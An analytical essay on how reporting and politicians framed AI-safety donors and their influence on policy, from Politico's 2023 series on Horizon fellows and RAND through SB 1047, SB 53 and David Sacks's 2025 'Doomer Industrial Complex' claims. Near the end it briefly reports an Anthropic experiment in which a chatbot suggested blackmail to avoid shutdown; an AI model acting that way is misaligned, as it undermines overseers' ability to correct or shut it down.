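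The spring's biggest stories support part of her complaint. Time's note on Yudkowsky mentioned his institute but not the community that had formed around his writing, and Doocy called him "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", which gave viewers no idea who he was. The community's influence was also newsworthy. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalists' main forum, LessWrong, claiming that its ideas had "clearly" influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka had reason to overstate this, but readers of the Time essay would have wanted to know that Yudkowsky had helped inspire some of the people he wanted to shut down.

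The same context explains much less about what happened in May. Hinton had spent his career building neural networks, and a reporter who traced the ideas on LessWrong back to their funders would not have learned why he changed his mind. Weiss-Blatt's questions also apply to the people she quotes on her own side. LeCun, who compared the warnings to "an apocalyptic religion", worked for Meta, which stood to lose from a pause. Like many critics that year, she treats the background as a reason to stop listening. She writes that Yudkowsky's scenarios are "riddled with holes" but doesn't say what the holes are, and then writes that the scenarios' validity "hardly matters" any more.

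## Reporting on who pays for AI policy, September 2023 to 2024

Weiss-Blatt complained that reporters rarely asked who paid for the warnings about AI. Politico, which covers government in Washington and Europe, made that its main question from September 2023. Its reporters traced who funded the people advising ministers and senators on AI, and provided far more evidence for the donor-influence frame than it had before.

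### Rishi Sunak's advisers

Politico's reporting began in London on 14 September 2023 with Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. In March the British government had proposed a light-touch approach to AI. By the summer Sunak, the prime minister, was preparing a summit on the dangers of the most advanced systems. He had also chosen Ian Hogarth, an investor whose Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" was widely read, to lead a £100 million task force. Clarke linked this change to people around the government with ties to effective altruism.

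The ties were real, but it is much easier to show who advised a government than why ministers listened, and Sunak had other reasons to change course. In May he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Hinton had left Google the same month. An adviser who knew nothing of effective altruism could have recommended the same summit after reading the newspapers.

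### The Horizon fellowships

The most influential article of the series, Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, appeared on 13 October 2023. It is mostly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains specialists in AI and biosecurity. Horizon then helps them find posts for a year or two in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*

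Bordelon argued that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded Horizon, which paid fellows who were helping to write AI rules. Critics cited in his reporting feared this would tilt policy towards extinction risk and towards rules that suit large AI companies. The evidence for each of these claims is weaker than for the one before it.

| Step | Evidence in the article | Status |
|---|---|---|
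| Open Philanthropy funds Horizon | Nearly $3 million set aside in 2022 for the first fellows | Documented |
| Horizon pays fellows | Horizon's website, documents and interviews | Documented |
| Fellows sit in offices that write AI rules | Names of offices, most of which confirmed the posts | Documented |
| Fellows shape those rules | A general job description and photographs from one meeting | Partly documented |
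| Policy tilts towards extinction risk | Critics' fears and remarks by senators | Inferred |
| Large AI firms benefit | Personal and financial ties, and a disputed argument about licences | Ties documented, benefit inferred |

Neither organisation disputed the funding. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own organisation. Even then, he said, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". He wouldn't say how much more it had spent since the first grant. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said Horizon now operated independently, but didn't answer when Bordelon asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

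Horizon was only about a year old, but it had placed fellows with all three senators whom Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on for AI legislation. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows had gone to the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and to two important committees.

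The fellows' work there is less clear. Open Philanthropy had written that they would be "drafting legislation", and photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI in September. But Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesman wouldn't say whether the senator's fellow was helping with the licensing plan. These offices had reason to play down outsiders' role, but Bordelon did not identify a clause in any bill that a fellow had written.

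He also questioned Horizon's claim that it didn't select people for their beliefs. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, it welcomed "ideological diversity" and didn't require any particular worldview. Horizon could easily have been telling the truth about its screening and still have attracted mostly people who shared its funder's worries.

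### From fellowships to policy

Bordelon's best evidence that anyone was pressing for a particular law was an email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that advises the US government. On 19 April 2023 Alstott sent several members of another philanthropic network a proposal to license advanced AI. He claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said that Alstott had wanted secrecy because the draft wasn't final. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research in April and $10 million for biosecurity in May. When Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September, Mitt Romney said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

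RAND denied that any funder could influence its conclusions. A simpler defence is that its chief executive, Jason Matheny, already held them. He had published a paper called *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in 2007, years before Open Philanthropy existed. Open Philanthropy later gave him millions of dollars to spend on this cause at his own discretion. Before joining RAND, he had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. A senator who heard from experts at both institutions might have thought that two independent bodies agreed, without knowing that Matheny had founded one and ran the other, and that both took money from the same donor. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, therefore wanted "full disclosure of where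 these folks are coming from".

The charge that all this served AI companies depends on several connections. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Dustin Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, a year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. An Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Moskovitz replied that any returns from his Anthropic investment would go to charity. That answers the suspicion of greed, though he might still have wanted the company to do well.

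Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licences would entrench a few companies because only they could afford to comply, a result economists call regulatory capture. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones, whose systems are less dangerous. Both could be right, since a high threshold protects start-ups that stay small but also protects OpenAI from those that want to catch up. Bordelon's own reporting complicates the idea that the network was buying a rule for Anthropic. Altman had asked Congress for licences, but Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners".

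The article contains all three frames. The billionaires are in the headline, and the rival causes are in the subheading, in the phrase "boxing out other worries". The science fiction is in a quote from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He summarised the other side's case as "It's going to take over the world, Terminator, blah blah blah", then asked what the claims were based on and how likely they were to come true. These were good questions, but Bordelon didn't put them to anyone who might have answered them.

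Venkatasubramanian's more serious argument was that Congress loses interest in technology quickly, so "we get one shot". If he is right, legislators who use that chance to address extinction risk will not return to bias and privacy a year later.

### The companies pay for fellows too

Seven weeks later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported on a rival programme. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in Congress for 50 years, had added six fellows to work on AI. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money, and Horizon gave $150,000. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the scheme to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, and the fellows were in their offices by October.

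These companies had a more direct interest in the outcome than Moskovitz did, since they would have to obey whatever Congress passed. They defended themselves much as Open Philanthropy had, saying they had no role in choosing the fellows or their placements. Stretton objected to this programme as well, comparing it to banks paying the staff of the Banking Committee. Again Bordelon could show who paid and where the fellows worked, but not what they changed. The December article is therefore as much proof of capture by Microsoft as the October article is of capture by effective altruists.

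Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds already had Horizon fellows when they took fellows from AAAS. The fellows' backers didn't all want the same laws. IBM, which helped pay for the AAAS group, was by then campaigning against restrictions on freely available AI models, while many people in the extinction-risk movement supported such restrictions.

Critics and defenders of both programmes agreed that outsiders were doing this work because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and pays too little to keep specialists. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, told Bordelon that he once had to ask a big technology company for help with a cybersecurity bill, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He founded TechCongress, whose fellowships no longer take corporate money. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving and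 recommends Horizon, quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Founders Pledge also reports that Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows and that all who finished stayed in policy or public service, which can be read as a sign of either public spirit or lasting influence.

### How the story travelled

Outlets on the left and the right repeated Bordelon's October article. TYT (2023), the left-wing online network behind The Young Turks, discussed it the same day. Miguel (2023) retold it a day later in *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, for The New American, the magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society. Lazzaro (2023) summarised it in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, for a Fortune newsletter. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, offered its own version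 free to other publishers.

| Retelling | Kept | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TYT | Horizon's reply and the watchdog's objection | Workers, policing, personal data and corporate power | What the Senate offices said their fellows did |
| Lazzaro | The list of offices with fellows | "Covertly", and the lobbying budgets of big technology firms | Horizon's name and every reply |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | Open Philanthropy's reply about Horizon | "Left-wing", and the donors' gifts to Democrats | Horizon's reply and the watchdog's objection |
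| Miguel | The case against licences and Open Philanthropy's reply about Horizon | An "authoritarian playbook" | Horizon's reply and Moskovitz's promise about his returns |

Every later version was more certain than the original. Skaggs had said that the arrangement suggested an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy. The Young Turks called this "very obvious". Lazzaro wrote that the funder was "covertly" wielding influence, although Horizon listed its fellows on its website, where Bordelon found many of them. It would be fairer to say that the information was public but few people in Washington had looked for it.

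Lazzaro also made a useful comparison that Bordelon had left out. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for Horizon's first fellows. This somewhat understates Open Philanthropy's relative spending on AI policy, because it excludes the funder's far larger grants to think tanks and includes the companies' lobbying on everything from tax to antitrust.

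The New American made the worst error. Bordelon had reported a $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, and the magazine printed the figure as $5.2 billion. It also reversed the critics' argument. Raji wanted Congress to regulate the AI products already in use, but the magazine used her remarks to argue that fear was a pretext for more government.

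The panel on The Young Turks used the critics' argument as the critics had, to call for labour and consumer agencies to regulate AI. One guest said that the "terminator scenario" hid the threat to workers. Cenk Uygur, the programme's founder, then explained why viewers should distrust the movement's donors. He compared corporations to machines with one line of code, "maximize profit", which pursue profit regardless of the harm to anything in their path, including the people who made them. This is the movement's own central argument, and it closely resembles Huw Price's furniture factory example.

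### RAND and President Biden's order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. One section required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. In December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped write the order. Senator Cruz later wrote in a letter to Matheny that Politico had described "substantial" written drafts from RAND staff, while RAND's spokesperson had spoken of initial recommendations for some provisions (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny had told a staff meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed" a coming White House action.

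RAND's contribution to the executive order is the best-documented case of influence in Politico's series, since only the extent of it was disputed. Cruz noted that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott had made in his Senate testimony. This suggests influence, but other experts were recommending some of the same measures, and officials could have rejected the drafts. The order also dealt with harms that AI does today, which is evidence against the idea that RAND had persuaded the White House to care only about extinction.

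Six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, reacted next. On 14 December they wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the AI Safety Institute that Biden wanted. The signatories, listed in the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), included the committee's chairman and its senior Democrat. They praised NIST's work on AI but worried that it might fund outside groups whose research nobody could check, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023).

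Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* focused on RAND, although the lawmakers had not named any recipients. Two anonymous sources, one of whom worked for a major technology company, told Politico that RAND was among them. A footnote in the lawmakers' letter slightly supports this, since it cites a RAND report on biological weapons as an example of research without peer review. The committee itself objected to NIST's procedure. NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it meant to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition, and then had not mentioned this at a public meeting or a later briefing. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not decided anything.

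The letter complained about secrecy and scientific standards, and only the article about it mentioned the donors. But at least one signatory, Valerie Foushee, shared the critics' wider view. She had told a hearing in October that extinction risks were "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction".

### "An epic infiltration"

At the end of 2023 Politico turned from the movement's funding to its members' behaviour. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described effective altruists as a "small army" that had brought religious fervour to a city of incremental policymakers. A biosecurity researcher, Nancy Connell, called the movement a "cult" and said its members could be recognised by their use of three initials, like Sam Bankman-Fried. An anonymous researcher described "an epic infiltration", and others mentioned shared houses and unconventional relationships. None of this is evidence about whether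 AI is dangerous or whether a licensing law would work.

The same article contains better evidence. Several critics asked for anonymity because they feared losing grants from funders close to the movement. Others may have kept quiet for the same reason, which would mean money was affecting the debate without changing anyone's mind. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had studied computer science, believed that the people warning him were sincere, but he complained that hardly any of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. His first-hand account of what he was asked to do supports the distraction argument better than any of the quotations about cults.

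Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that critics had once called the organization's work on pandemics speculative too. He said that experts disagreed about AI and that "it's crucial to weigh the arguments, not dismiss them". Samuel Hammond, an economist and ally of the movement, said that people who called extinction a distraction were "full of it". He also said, without giving a source, that billions of dollars had gone to activists on the other side.

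Politico soon revised the impression that the movement had taken over Washington. Its 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch were winning the argument against strict rules. Lieu, who had once said that AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". A few dozen fellows may have kept the subject on the agenda, but they did not control the outcome, and Congress passed no licensing law that year.

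### Senator Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024 Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies asking who paid their AI staff. He was interested in the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows universities and non-profits to lend employees to the government. In the letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he cited Bordelon's October article in Politico as evidence of "reasonable concerns". He also cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying for staff at the National Security Council and two departments.

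Cruz then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were steering policy from the inside. His press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, made "Big Tech" the subject of the inquiry, and Axios' *Scoop* (2024) presented it as a story about tech money. In his September letter to RAND, Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. That was false, because Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Eleven months earlier, reporting had described it as a donor with ties to the two companies.

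Cruz used Politico's evidence about the donors but left out why its sources objected to them. Venkatasubramanian had worried that talk of extinction would crowd out work on discrimination by algorithms, a main theme of the Blueprint he had co-written. But in the July letter, Cruz called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" that would justify censorship. Late in the year, he asked the Justice Department to investigate a British research group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, as a possible unregistered foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

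Better evidence about one such loan of staff came out in April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on government records of Matheny's time in the White House, when he recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 act. Buchanan later helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic supported. Georgetown paid his salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost, although his case looks like a link from donor to policy. Buchanan said he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper, which is unsympathetic to the movement, added that such ties don't prove that donors dictated anything, because donors often support people who already agree with them.

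### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, five weeks after Bordelon's first article, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no details, and many reporters and investors settled on effective altruism as the explanation. The Wall Street Journal ran an article titled *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in the company, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

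Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy before joining CSET. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations, and Cruz pointed out in his letter to RAND that she was also an adjunct scientist there. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, were not known as effective altruists.

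This explanation fits badly with Politico's story of the previous month. In October Bordelon had mentioned D'Angelo as a link between Moskovitz and OpenAI, because he sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. In November D'Angelo voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive. People who followed both stories would have read first that effective altruists were protecting OpenAI from competition, and then that they had nearly destroyed it. These can't both have been the plan of a single network, though different people with the same friends could easily have done such different things.

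Later accounts pointed to a loss of trust. On 20 November Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which attributed the board's decision to a breakdown in the relationship between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had commissioned the review and did not publish the full version, so the summary alone would be weak evidence. But Altman's opponents gave similar accounts. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. In 2025 Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and that much of the material came from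 Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer.

Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, and a board that fears extinction may be less forgiving of that than other boards. But Sutskever and Murati supplied much of the case against Altman, and belief in effective altruism doesn't explain why they did.

### California's SB 1047

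In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. In its final form it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

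Opponents portrayed the bill as the work of doomers with rich backers. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety did co-sponsor it, and Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.2 million. In July critics found a more direct conflict of interest. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety, and the bill might have brought it customers. Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares.

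SB 1047 also tested the idea that safety rules benefit the largest companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. Anthropic asked for a weaker version and, after legislators had made many of the changes it wanted, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Two former OpenAI employees pointed out that Altman had asked Congress for regulation, but his company then opposed an actual bill. Altman may have hoped for a federal licence on better terms. Still, the opposition from most of the leading firms suggests that SB 1047 was not designed to protect them from competition.

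The bill's opponents also had financial interests. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, campaigned against it, and Fei-Fei Li, a respected scientist who criticised it, had recently founded a company with the firm's money. Her investors' interests don't refute her main argument, which was that the bill would hurt universities and small developers who build on freely available models.

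Zoe Lofgren, who had signed the House Science Committee's letter, told Wiener that his bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation. The bill's supporters were more varied than the story about donors suggested, and included Hinton, Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members were fighting companies that wanted to copy their faces and voices.

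Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that rules based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller systems used in risky ways, and could give the public a false sense of security. Companies and members of Congress from his own party had lobbied him for weeks, so his stated reason may not have been the only one. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

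## The "Doomer Industrial Complex", 2025 to June 2026

Senator Cruz had investigated the movement's donors while his party was in opposition. Republicans took over the White House in January 2025, and officials there soon used the donors to explain why so many Americans distrust AI.

### From Paris to "fear-mongering"

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to the text in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he had come to discuss AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", a reference to Rishi Sunak's summit. The Washington Times (2025) also quoted his next sentence, in which he said that power plants and chip factories would win the future instead. Vance added that he did not mean that "all concerns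 about safety go out the window", as Hodges (2025) reported in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. A year later, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled that he had also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, developed that suggestion. At first he argued mainly about forecasts. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) covers an August 2025 post in which he made the testable claim that the "doomer" predictions had failed. He wrote that the leading models were close in capability and that none was improving itself fast enough to leave the others behind.

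By October Sacks was questioning Anthropic's motives. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, published an essay about his "appropriate fear" of the technology it builds, Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

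A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), listed those areas in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He mentioned a $200 million defence agreement, the company's praise for President Trump's AI plan and its hiring of Republicans, and he quoted Vance with approval. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treated the statement as appeasement, since Sacks had also accused the company of making "woke AI". Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, an investor, had defended the company. In December Amodei held meetings in Washington, which Semafor's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* described as an attempt to mend relations.

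Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether both sides were hypocritical. Sacks and several colleagues came from wealthy technology circles themselves, and Anthropic was raising and spending billions to advance the systems it said it feared. Either charge may be fair, but neither helps a reader decide whether the fear is justified or the proposed rules are good.

### Where the billion dollars comes from

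In November Sacks extended the accusation from one company to the whole movement. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI with $1 billion of "propaganda money". *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*, an earlier rebuttal on LessWrong, had complained that he was always talking about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex".

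Sacks took the billion-dollar figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of press coverage who had urged reporters in 2023 to look into the movement's funding. By the time Sacks wrote, she had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. One of her posts, saved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, shows how she reached her total. She had two summaries of public data, which came to $500 million and $883 million. Neither included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, and adding it brought the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

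Her total therefore passed $1 billion only because it included the institute's money, most of which came from Buterin's 2021 cryptocurrency gift. Receiving a gift is different from spending it on persuasion. The other sums quoted also measure different things.

| Total | Whose money | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m or $883m, in the summaries Weiss-Blatt used | Donors linked to effective altruism | Up to early 2025 | Work on existential risk from AI |
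| $1.1bn or $1.5bn, by Weiss-Blatt's addition | The same donors, plus the Future of Life Institute | Up to early 2025 | The same work, plus money the institute may not have spent |
| About $850m, adding up yearly and cumulative figures | Coefficient Giving | Up to the end of 2025 | Grants on AI risk |
| About $550m, with some double counting | The main AI safety funders | 2025 alone | Grants on AI safety |
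| $5.9bn, by the Bull Moose Project's count | A wide network around effective altruism | Six years | Grants, lobbying and political causes |

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) reports that Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million by 2023. The third row adds the funder's own figures for the next two years to that total. The fourth row comes from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum whose estimates are often best guesses. The two rows together suggest that Sacks's number was about right for late 2025, even without Buterin's gift. It was out of date by 2026, when Coefficient Giving alone expected to spend that much in a year.

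The Bull Moose Project is an advocacy group that supports Trump's "America First" policies. No account of AI grants comes close to its figure of $5.9 billion, so that figure must include a great deal of other giving. A New York Post article excerpted on the link-sharing site Bubbles mentioned $611 million in political donations and another $37.8 billion in pledges. According to the article, 99.8 per cent of the donations to candidates went to Democrats. Those figures are relevant to the donors' politics. But The Next Web reported that about half of the $2 billion Coefficient Giving planned to give away in 2026 was for GiveWell's global health charities, so a total that counts such money as spending on AI fear is misleading.

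Sacks was least accurate about what the money bought. Campos and Schiff list training for young researchers, conferences, academic work and new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites examples including a Stanford test of how well AI models can hack, software for checking code written by AI, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field. Technical safety research took almost half of the funder's AI budget in 2025. Some of the rest paid for policy advocacy, and research findings can also frighten people, but most of this spending seems poorly suited to a propaganda campaign.

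Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", a view it said leaders across the political spectrum shared. The funder was looking for more donors, so it had a motive for making its sums look small. It estimated that philanthropy for climate change was about 20 times larger. Weiss-Blatt's strongest point, that the movement is "top down", still holds after these corrections. Campos and Schiff also describe it as led by an elite, unlike environmentalism, which began with broad public support.

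### Whether the money frightened the public

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 per cent of people in China thought that AI did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos asked the same question in many countries, and Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 published the results. Only 40 per cent of Canadians and 36 per cent of the Dutch agreed, though American donors had spent much less on persuading them. Indonesians and Thais were nearly as hopeful as the Chinese. The American figure had also risen by four points since 2022, during the years when safety funding grew fastest.

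Weiss-Blatt, Sacks's own source, gave his argument little support. She wrote in her newsletter, listed on Reletter as *AI Panic*, that stories of human extinction had "failed to resonate with the public". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI. If the donors had been trying to make Americans fear extinction, they had achieved little with a billion dollars.

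The donors later started paying for mass communication. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post investigation that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for people who make online videos. During the fellowship, they had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. At that rate, the projects would cost about 0.2 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's $665 million total each year.

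The investigation called this a change of strategy, because for a decade wealthy donors had mainly tried to persuade elite institutions. Paid collaborations reach far more people, which explains the change. One drew 1.6 million views for the campaign group ControlAI, while all the videos on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000. But Hank Green, whose science channel ran a video sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

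Drew Spartz, one of the speakers in Berkeley, supplied better evidence for Sacks than the poll did. He had made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from further down in Anthropic's paper, and then it reached 10 million views. This is sensationalism, but it is common on YouTube and doesn't require a billionaire's funding. The newsletter This Week in Startups then used Sacks's phrase in its headline for the Post's investigation, *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*.

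### Who would gain from which rule

The charge against Anthropic is more precise. As Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes it, Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only the company can easily follow, and start-ups and the makers of freely available models drop out. Whether this would happen depends on the specific rules.

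| Rule | Who would carry the burden | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported | Mainly AI developers with annual revenue above $500m | Large developers that already publish safety plans, a little |
| A ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed | States, which would lose power to regulate | AI companies, including Anthropic |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic supported | Chip makers such as Nvidia | American AI developers, including Anthropic |
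| Government approval before release, which Clark opposed in 2023 | Every developer of advanced models, especially those that release them freely | Developers with lawyers and compliance staff |

SB 53, the narrower bill that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is a poor tool for regulatory capture. Amodei wrote that it exempted every company with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He slightly overstated the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a very large model must still publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Publishing documents costs little compared with training such a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also already published safety plans, so the law gave Anthropic no special advantage over its closest rivals.

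Amodei also argued that Anthropic could not want to hurt start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. That answers only part of the charge, since regulatory capture would be aimed at start-ups that train their own models and compete with Anthropic, rather than at customers that build apps on its models.

Sacks overstated Anthropic's influence on the defeat of the ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban from Trump's budget bill by 99 votes to 1, a margin too wide to attribute to one AI company. Anthropic's position also went against its narrow interest, since a ban would have spared it the cost of complying with different laws in different states. The company said it would have preferred a single federal standard.

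The export controls fit the theory best, because they make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with Anthropic. Amodei defended them as a matter of national security and pointed out that Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled businesses. He may well be sincere, but a company can still benefit from a rule its managers believe in. Sacks, who wanted looser controls, did not use this example when he accused Anthropic of damaging start-ups.

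A rule requiring approval before release would threaten competition the most. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. An agency that wanted to avoid blame would probably refuse to approve downloadable models. Critics on the left and right can therefore agree with Sacks about licences without believing his account of Anthropic's motives.

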